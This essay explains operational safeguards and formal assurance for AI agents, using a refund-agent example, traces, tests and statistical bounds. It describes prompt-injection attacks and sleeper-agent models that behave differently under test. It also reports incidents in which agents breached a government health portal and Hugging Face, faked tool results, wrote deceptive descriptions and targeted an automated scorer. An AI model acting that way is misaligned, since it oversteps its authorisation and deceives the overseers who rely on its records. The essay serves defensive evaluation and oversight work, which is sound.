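# Operational safeguards and formal assurance for AI agents

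## How agents act through a framework, and what can be claimed about them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps. The tools are ordinary functions, such as a database lookup or a payment request, which other software runs when the model calls them. While a chatbot stops after writing an answer, an agent plans, acts, reads the result and continues until it has finished or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, draws roughly this distinction. Some tools only fetch information, while others change something outside the agent, for example by making a payment, deleting a file or sending a message. Engineers call such a change a side effect.

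Companies that deploy agents guard against bad side effects mainly by recording each run, testing the agent before release, monitoring it and having a person approve the riskier steps. Formal assurance is more demanding because it requires a mathematical proof that a system, under stated assumptions, cannot break a stated rule. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare this aim to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, and they want a similar safeguard for agents. Both approaches operate largely in the software between the model and the world.

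### The agent loop

That software is the agent framework. LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK are two that companies build on. A developer gives the framework a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each, and the framework then runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the conversation so far, the company's instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with plain text or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
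3. The framework parses the request. If the arguments are not well formed, there is nothing to run; the OpenAI SDK, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, raises an error at this point.
4. The framework runs the function. If the call has a side effect, it happens here.
5. The framework adds the result to the conversation and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the run reaches a limit on the number of turns.

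Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." When a model requests a refund, ordinary code moves the money, and a programmer can write that code to block the request. Most of what follows about safeguards depends on this fact. The one large exception is that some tools, including web search and code execution, can run on the model provider's own servers. The company's application is then usually notified only after the call has run, too late for a check inside the company's framework to stop it.

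### A refund agent and its four rules

Consider a customer-service agent for an online shop. It has three tools. `read_order` returns an order's record, including the customer, the price, the payment method and any notes. `issue_refund` takes an order number, an amount and a payment method, and sends the money. `send_email` takes an address and a text. The shop sets four rules:

1. No refund above $200 without prior approval of that order and amount.
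2. Refunds go only to the original payment method.
3. Customer data goes only to that customer.
4. The agent does not mislead the customer.

The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) gave a model a shop's written policy, tools for working with a database of users, products and orders, and a tool for handing the conversation to a human. A second language model played the customer. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), this setting became popular because the agent's output is both a conversation and a series of operations with consequences. The same paper reports that audits of the benchmark found small ambiguities in the policy that could change whether a run counted as a success.

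The four rules also differ in what is needed to check them. Software can check rules 1 and 2 from the tool call, its arguments and the shop's records by comparing the amount with $200, looking for an approval, and comparing the payment method with the one on the order. Moon and Varshney call such rules boundary-enforceable. Rule 3 is partly boundary-enforceable. Software can check an email's address because it is an argument of the tool call, but whether the text contains another customer's details is harder to determine unless the framework tracks whose records the agent has read. Rule 4 depends on what a sentence means to its reader, and Moon and Varshney say their method cannot cover truthfulness and non-deception.

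This is a favourable case. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a sample of about a million tool calls, of which software engineering accounted for nearly half and customer service for a few percent at most. A coding agent often has a tool that runs any command, which is far harder to restrict than three functions with a few arguments.

### Where software or a person can step in

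LangChain's *Custom middleware* documents six points at which a developer can insert code: before and after the whole run, before and after each model call, and in a wrapper around each model call or each tool call. The tool-call wrapper matters most for side effects because the developer's code receives the proposed call and can run the function once, several times or not at all. It can refuse a refund, for example, by not running `issue_refund`.

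Checks elsewhere in the loop have less information or run later. A check on the customer's first message can turn away an abusive request, but there is no refund to examine yet. A check on what `read_order` returns can look for suspicious text before the model reads it. A check on the final answer can still hold back a false statement to the customer, but it cannot reverse a refund from three steps earlier or recall an email sent through `send_email`. Developers could also easily overlook gaps in coverage. In the OpenAI SDK, when several agents share a job, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the one that produces the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

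A person can also be involved at several points. They may approve a plan in advance, accept or reject a tool call while the framework holds it (an approval step), watch the run, or investigate afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, objects to treating "human in the loop" as a single safeguard because the person has different information at each point. For example, a supervisor who approves the plan "refund the broken tablet" cannot see that the agent will later name the wrong card. If the agent sends the money before asking, the survey counts the exchange as notification rather than control.

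Survey and usage data give a partial picture of how much of this companies use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of them with deployed systems. According to figures cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. These estimates rely on a model's classifications of one provider's traffic, and Anthropic may not have been able to see every safeguard. The low figure for irreversible actions is also less reassuring for the refund agent, because one of the three things it can do is email customers, which is Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action.

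A common safeguard beneath the loop is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a process can reach, whatever it tries. The shop could run its agent in a sandbox that allows connections only to the order database, the payment service and the mail server. The agent could not then open the payroll files, but it could still send a refund to the wrong card, because the sandbox allows connections to the payment service.

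### Why an agent may take a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than anyone authorised. Suppose a customer's $340 coffee machine arrives broken and nobody has answered the request for approval. The agent finds that a supervisor approved a refund of the same size for this customer last month, treats that as sufficient, and pays, even though Rule 1 requires approval for the specific order being refunded. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar coding incident among the company's own staff. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated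 check stopped it.

An agent may make an honest mistake, misjudging the facts or what an action will affect. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a run from a successor to τ-bench in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet and asks for the refund to go to a credit card. The customer had paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy did not allow a refund to the credit card. The agent had the order record but agreed anyway. A check on the proposed call stopped the refund, which would have broken rule 2.

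The third reason is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads in order to redirect it. For example, a fraudster might write in an order's delivery notes that the agent must email him another customer's order details. When `read_order` returns the notes, that text enters the conversation alongside the shop's real instructions, and a vulnerable model may obey it and break rule 3. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) contains a milder case, in which a user asks only for a status update on a ticket, and a comment in the ticket claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount.

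Last, the model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. For example, training could leave the refund agent with a drive to close tickets. The agent might then break rule 4 by telling an angry customer that the finance department is reviewing her refund, when it knows it sent nothing to finance. It would do this because customers who hear this tend to stop writing. As of March 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not see misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for misalignment before release.

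The list has at least one gap. In another task of the Eon benchmark, the operator instructs the agent never to tell customers that a refund was refused, and to say instead that the request is with finance. An agent that follows this instruction misleads the customer without being overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned in Anthropic's sense.

Anthropic's remedy for all four causes is to block the action. A check can compare the payment method with the order record without determining why the model named the wrong card. But the cause matters a good deal for claims about how reliable the agent or the check is.

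### Three strengths of claim

Moon and Varshney sort safety claims by the range of situations they cover. For the refund agent and rule 2, the three strengths look like this:

- An *empirical* claim covers the cases someone tried. The shop ran 500 test conversations, and in none of them did a refund go to the wrong payment method.
- A *distributional* claim bounds the failure rate on a stated distribution of inputs. If *D* is the mix of conversations the shop received last month, then for a conversation drawn from *D* the probability of a misdirected refund is at most ε, say one in a thousand.
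- A *universal* claim covers every action the model could emit. Whatever sequence of tool calls comes out of the model, the framework issues no refund to a payment method other than the one on the order.

Moon and Varshney write this as a chain of sets, in which the scenarios covered by an empirical claim are contained in those covered by a distributional claim, which are contained in those covered by a universal claim. The chain ranks the claims only by coverage. A distributional claim with ε above zero allows some failures, so it can be true of an agent that has already misdirected a refund. In practice, such a bound also has a confidence level if it is estimated from a sample. The universal claim instead describes what the framework lets through, and doesn't specify how often the model tries something forbidden.

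The paper also ranks existing methods by the strongest claim each can support. It rates adversarial testing and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning as empirical, and training methods as distributional at best, when their assumptions hold. It also rates sandboxes as empirical, because engineers audit them in operation and do not prove them correct; a Linux kernel flaw that let processes gain extra privileges went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The only method it rates as universal is its own, a proof about the framework, which has been carried out for one deliberately small framework. The ratings come from proponents of the top-rated method, but the three categories are useful even to a reader who doesn't accept every rating.

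The four causes show why. Honest mistakes occur in ordinary traffic, so a sample of that traffic helps estimate how often they will recur, provided that the customers and the model stay much the same. With prompt injection, the attacker chooses the input, so last month's conversations are a poor guide to what he will write. A misaligned model could be worse still if it can tell a test from real use. Moon and Varshney cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden bad behaviour survived safety training because they distinguished training from deployment. A claim that holds for any action is attractive against an attacker or a model of that sort, but it is available only for rules that software can decide at the boundary, which excludes the lie about the finance department.

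Some rules also need stronger claims than others. A shop can absorb an occasional misdirected refund, much as it absorbs shoplifting, but it cannot so easily absorb the harm of emailing a customer's new address to the former husband she moved away from. Each safeguard, whether a trace, a test, an approval step, an automated reviewer or a proof, should therefore be judged by how strong a claim it supports, for which rules, and whether that is enough for the harm at stake.

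## What a trace of a run shows

A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results from one run. Engineers usually open it first after an agent has done something wrong, and tests, monitors and human reviewers mostly use some version of it too.

### Spans

Tracing software divides a run into spans, each covering one operation with a start and an end, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span records its own identifier, its trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the span it began inside, so a viewer can rebuild the run as a tree. By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK opens a trace when a run starts and adds a span for each agent turn, model call, function call, check on inputs or outputs, and handoff, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, a model call's span contains the inputs, outputs,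 model name and token count. The agent that receives a handoff gets the first agent's span as its parent, which keeps the whole conversation in one tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records for software of all kinds, is working out common names for agents' spans. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call's span is named after the operation and the model. Tool spans must now include the tool's name (Greptime, 2026), so a refund would appear as `execute_tool issue_refund`. The conventions are not settled. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they moved in June 2026 to their own repository, which by 21 August still marked them as in development and had no official release. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a company's saved search for the old field would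 miss traces that use only the new one.

### A wrongful refund, span by span

Suppose the shop has put a reception agent in front of its refund agent, and the refund agent has paid for the broken $340 coffee machine without approval. An invented trace of the run might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Time | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent: reception | 14:02:10–14:02:13 | Customer reports that order 5821 arrived broken |
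| 2 | 1 | Model call | 14:02:10–14:02:12 | Output: pass the conversation to refunds |
| 3 | 1 | Handoff | 14:02:12–14:02:13 | From reception to refunds |
| 4 | 1 | Agent: refunds | 14:02:13–14:02:24 | Conversation so far |
| 5 | 4 | Model call | 14:02:13–14:02:15 | Output: call `read_order` for order 5821 |
| 6 | 4 | Tool call: `read_order` | 14:02:15–14:02:16 | Result: $340, paid by Visa; note that a supervisor approved a $340 refund on order 4410 last month |
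| 7 | 4 | Model call | 14:02:16–14:02:20 | Output: call `issue_refund` for order 5821, $340, Visa |
| 8 | 4 | Tool call: `issue_refund` | 14:02:20–14:02:21 | Result: "accepted" |
| 9 | 4 | Model call | 14:02:21–14:02:24 | Output: text telling the customer the refund is on its way |

The trace shows that the refund agent requested a $340 refund on order 5821 and that the framework ran the call immediately. The only approval the agent had read was for a different order. On this evidence, the agent broke rule 1 in span 7.

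But a supervisor might have approved order 5821 by telephone, or in a ticketing system that the framework does not trace, and an investigator would have to look there. "Accepted" is only the payment service's first reply, so it does not establish that the customer has the money. The trace also does not show the cause, because the same nine spans could result from overeagerness or an honest mistake. The model may have treated last month's approval as good enough, which would be overeagerness, or it may have misread 4410 as 5821, which would be an honest mistake.

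A trace alone is only enough to reconstruct a known failure. To find a failure among thousands of runs, someone has to look for it. The shop could search every night for refunds above $200 with no matching approval, which would catch this one. To find breaches of rule 4, on misleading the customer, a person or a model would have to read the conversations. Tracing also can't prevent a failure. The tracing code records span 8 as the money leaves but can't stop the payment, which would require a separate check.

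### Locating the faulty step

Nine spans are easy to read, but real runs can be far longer, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task exactly. A failed run is a transcript *H* = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ), where *h*ᵢ is one agent's output at step *i*. The annotation marks the mistake step *e*, the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, and the method under test predicts a step *ê*. Step accuracy is the probability that *ê* = *e*. Agent accuracy is the probability that the same agent acted at both steps, which is much easier to get right. The coffee-machine run has four outputs (spans 2, 5, 7 and 9), three of them from the refund agent. Picking one at random would identify the right agent three times in four and the right step one time in four.

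*TRAIL* (2025) consists of 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which annotators marked 841 errors, nearly six per trace. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), some traces come from a multi-agent research system, and the others, which are markedly longer, come from a single coding agent. Methods are scored on whether they find the span that contains an error, whether they assign the right one of more than 20 categories, such as tool misuse, and whether they get both right together.

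The other dataset, Who&When, tests whether a model can identify the one agent and step responsible for a failure. Models were tested in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, going through the steps in order, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining steps contains the error. Halving needs only seven questions for a run of 128 steps (log₂ 128), but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the step-level accuracy "miserable" even for frontier models.

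Work from August 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) describes the accuracy of state-of-the-art reasoning models on this task as limited. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to long transcripts, where models handle details less well. It proposes a separate filter that detects anomalous executions and then passes only the relevant evidence to the model. Adding the filter to six existing methods improved agent accuracy by 11.2% and step accuracy by 7.7%. These gains are useful, but accuracy was low to begin with, so the answers are still not dependable.

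The failure step is also less definite than a single accuracy figure suggests. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) ties it to the point after which every feasible continuation fails. In the coffee-machine run, that point depends on the framework. If nothing checks refunds, failure is inevitable once the model has produced span 7, but a framework with a check could still refuse the call. An engineer can reasonably use these methods to decide where to start reading a trace, but they are a weak basis for deciding what to blame.

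All these experiments also start from a run already known to have failed. A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out.

### What the records of two incidents revealed, and when

An OpenAI agent failed in this way on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). In an internal run, OpenAI had given an experimental model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after a review of billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Hugging Face incident, described below, had prompted the review.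 OpenAI emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September.

OpenAI therefore had records from which it could reconstruct the breach, but for weeks no one there identified the right run. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australian government systems had not detected the breach either, and that the prime minister said an investigation would examine why. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the late search was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, as its models went through about 50 petabytes of data on about 7,000 dedicated processors.

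Even after OpenAI had found the run, its account of what happened changed. In the September email, OpenAI said a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. By the end of the month, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the company said the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though still no individual patient records.

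The Hugging Face incident left a much more detailed record. In July 2026 OpenAI was running security evaluations in which agents had to exploit test software, and on 11 July some of those agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between the agents to 12 May. An internal team saw such messages in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related outage in early July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July.

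OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it had studied the incident closely.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing events. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. It concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive, which server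 logs alone would hardly have revealed, seemed to be learning how the evaluation's automated scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators expect that other errors remain, but they considered the job completely infeasible in the time available without this help. These observations don't measure the analysis agents' accuracy, but they come from a real investigation and agree with the benchmark results.

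### Where the record is incomplete or false

Some gaps in a trace come from its settings. *Tracing*, the documentation of an unofficial version of the OpenAI SDK, lists one option that turns tracing off for a run and another that controls whether the trace includes sensitive inputs and outputs. It is reasonable for a shop to leave these inputs and outputs out, because a full trace copies customers' data into a second place. But without them, span 8 would show that the agent called `issue_refund` but not the amount refunded.

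Others arise because a tool span records a call's arguments and reply but not everything the call sets off. The difference is small for `issue_refund`, but a coding agent that can run any command can start a background process that continues after the span has closed, or leave material on somebody else's server. In another 2026 case, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German software wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

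To estimate how much their dataset was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the dataset covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts still lacked some activity, partly because the agents' containers had reset. No transcript gave times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

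The model's written reasoning needs separate caution because it is also model output and may not match whatever produced the action. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents often wrote openly that what they were doing was out of scope. A plan to cheat written before the cheating is strong evidence of intent, but innocent reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence, especially from a model that may know someone will read it. Agents can also write false explanations into the record. One used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

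Finally, an agent may be able to falsify the log. At least a fifth of the agents in the METR dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents had replaced part of the system that executed their tool calls, so the log was an accurate record of a false result. The investigators found no case of an agent editing its transcript afterwards. All the fakes they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

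Keeping the log out of the agent's reach is therefore not enough if the agent controls what goes into it. A second record, kept by the system that receives the agent's actions, helps. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of recovering about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs in a sandbox the agents had used and comparing them with its own platform logs. The shop can more simply use the payment service's ledger, which the refund agent cannot edit. Comparing the ledger with the traces each night would expose any refund that has no span, as well as spans for refunds that never went out.

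## What passing tests establishes

A company gets a trace only after the agent has run. Before release, it can test the agent in a copy of its systems, where a wrong refund costs nothing, and count the failures. A low count is reassuring, but it supports a weaker claim than it seems to.

### How companies test agents before release

Customer-service agents are often tested on simulated tasks like those in τ-bench. When the conversation with the simulated customer ends, a program compares the test database with the end state the task required. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces 507 such tasks, set in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support desks. Each check in a task scores 0 or 1, and the task's score is the product of its checks, so one failed check fails the run.

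For the broken coffee machine, the checks would require that order 5821 still has no refund and that no other record has changed. The agent could pass by any sensible route, such as explaining the rule or offering to wait for a supervisor, but not by paying the refund and then apologising. Such checks work well for rules 1 and 2, on approvals and payment methods. For rule 4 they are nearly useless, because a lie about the finance department leaves the database in the same state as an honest refusal. Li and colleagues check the agent's final message in only 30 of their 507 tasks.

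Attack suites use a similar arrangement but add prompt injections. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* (2026) gives a coding agent 35 tasks with injected instructions and 10 harmless ones, in a container without a network connection. The container holds fake secrets so that testers can see whether the agent tries to access them. The harmless tasks help testers identify an agent that resists every attack only because it refuses all work.

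Engineers also keep past failures as regression tests and repeat them after each change. Past successes should be included too, because a change can undo them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic puts on its coding agent's tool calls. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But the new version also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught, which the overall rate alone would not have shown.

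*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a 2026 proposal for testing agents in finance, recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs start and reporting each measure separately. This makes it harder to lower those minimums afterwards or to let good task completion make up for forbidden actions. Tests can also be wrong. An audit of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks found errors in 24, including incorrect answer keys.

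### Repeated runs and pass^k

An agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. Rounding differences and changing server load can be enough to change what an agent does. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of those every time.

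The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, which comes from the original τ-bench paper. It estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. If the tester ran a task *n* times and the agent succeeded *c* times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of those selections that contain only successes, and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

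If the refund agent passes the coffee-machine test in eight runs out of ten, pass^1 is 80% and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Only one of the 45 possible selections of eight runs contains only successes, so pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same numbers and concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of good service, but ten runs are too few to estimate pass^8 that precisely. With nine successes, the estimate would have been 20%, and raising the observed 80% to the eighth power gives 16.8%. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but for a reliable estimate from one experiment, testers need *n* well above *k*.

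Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs, a measure called pass^20. For the open-weight model Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Opus 5 was dependable on nearly half the tasks and did much worse on the rest. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. This pattern is encouraging because a company can find out which tasks the model does dependably.

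Consistency has improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues found that, over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks.

Pass^k and the plain success rate don't measure danger, because both count an unfinished request and a misdirected payment as one failure each. Li and colleagues gave each failed run a single label. For Opus 5, they labelled 96.4% of failures as problems with tools, such as not recovering from an unsuccessful lookup, and 2.0% as wrong changes to the records. Opus 5 failed 33.5% of its runs, so about one run in 150 was labelled as a wrong change. The true figure could be higher, since a run with a tool problem may also have left a wrong record. A customer whose request went unfinished can ask again, so the shop should care most about the rate of wrong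 changes.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose the shop tests for misdirected refunds and finds none. Let each run have the same unknown probability *p* of a failure, and let the runs be independent. The probability of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

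(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than a few dozen. The exact limit is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934, which also covers tests with failures. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) defines that bound as the largest failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than the test found is still at least a chosen value, here 5%.

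| Failure-free runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.1% | 408 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 720 | 0.42% | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 0.1 |

The 500 clean test conversations imagined earlier are therefore compatible with 60 misdirected refunds a day, and also with none. A clean test cannot distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails once in a million runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, for harmful text, that a sample with no bad outputs gives a lower bound of zero on their probability.

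To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 failure-free runs, which is thirty days of its traffic. It can pay for that many simulated conversations, or it can count live ones and let customers bear any failures. An agent exactly at the target rate would still misdirect a refund about every ten days. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 runs.

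The calculation also assumes that the shop notices every failure. That is realistic for rule 2 but not for rule 4. If a reader overlooked half of the lies, the limit would double.

### No successes in 720 attacks

In August 2026 Anthropic published a zero result of this kind. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with prompt injections in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data, financial fraud or phished passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's own automated review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, though OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

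The ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack on the same model. If an attack works either nearly always or nearly never, nine of the ten runs add almost no information. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives an upper limit of about 4% on the attack success rate for each Claude model, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 runs are treated as independent.

The right figure depends on how alike the repeats are. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a correlation of 0.78 between repeats of the same task for one Claude Sonnet model on ordinary tasks. By the standard formula for clustered samples, 720 runs in groups of ten would then be equivalent to 720/(1 + 9 × 0.78), or about 90, independent runs, and the limit would be 3.3%. The correlation comes from a different kind of test, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the right figure is much closer to 4% than to 0.4%.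 Li and colleagues also allow for similarity between repeats in their error estimates, by resampling whole tasks and keeping each task's 20 runs together.

Even the 4% figure holds only if the 72 scenarios resemble a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. The scenarios were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so no model in the published comparison faced attacks built specifically for it. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also makes the test easier than an attack by someone who can practise on Opus 5.

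The result is weak evidence about auto mode itself. With all permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average even without auto mode. The models probably account for most of the resistance to the attacks, and Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model rather than every safeguard in a deployment.

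Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. His caution was reasonable, because the bound can fail for several reasons unrelated to the arithmetic.

### When the next run is not like the tests

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to the attacks that an automated check misses, and it states the assumption that the test attacks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Attackers can break that assumption by reading the results and trying something else. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that within weeks of Anthropic's announcement a researcher named Rehberger published attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five. Rehberger warned that the samples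 were small, but three successes in five runs give a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 95% for that attack's success rate, so it was clearly unlike the 72 in the evaluation. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and an average over 72 known attacks puts no limit on the success rate of a new one, so the two results are consistent.

Ordinary inputs also change, and small differences can matter. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added to τ-bench's data a second customer who also matched the request. The benchmark's lookup tool returned only one record, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol changed the wrong account. In a separate experiment, the second record was on another page that the models could open, and both always opened it. A shop whose test database has no two customers who match the same request would never see this failure, however often it repeated its tests.

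Changes that should make no difference can also reduce reliability. When Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made cosmetic changes to the agents' desktop, the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well with simulated technical faults but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

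A model update is a larger change. The 300,000 clean runs belong to one combination of model, instructions, tools and framework, and a new model may fail where the old one did not, just as the strengthened auto mode missed 2% of what the earlier version had caught. Strictly, the count then starts again at zero. In practice a company will give the old record some weight, which may be sensible for a small change to the wording of a refund policy. But the formula does not determine that weight, so the company is relying on its engineers' judgement. If the model's provider releases a new version every month or two, a shop that counts live traffic could spend half the time each version is in use collecting evidence for it.

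Models that recognise tests pose a different problem, which more testing does not solve. Suppose an agent follows the rules when it thinks the customer is simulated and breaks them otherwise. A million simulated runs without a violation would then be strong evidence of a very low failure rate in simulations, but would put no limit on the rate in real use. The sleeper-agent experiments that Moon and Varshney cite show that a model can behave in roughly this way. Researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into those models, so the experiments do not measure how often it arises without such training.

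A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be targeting an automated scorer, which a live refund conversation does not have. Either way, the rate measured in tests differs from the rate in real use. A shop can make its tests harder to recognize, for example by replaying real conversations with the names and addresses changed, but it cannot easily show that the model mistook them for real use.

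### The case against proving very high reliability by testing

Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, explain why testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates even when all the assumptions hold. Both dealt with software that lives depend on, such as flight controls. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand.

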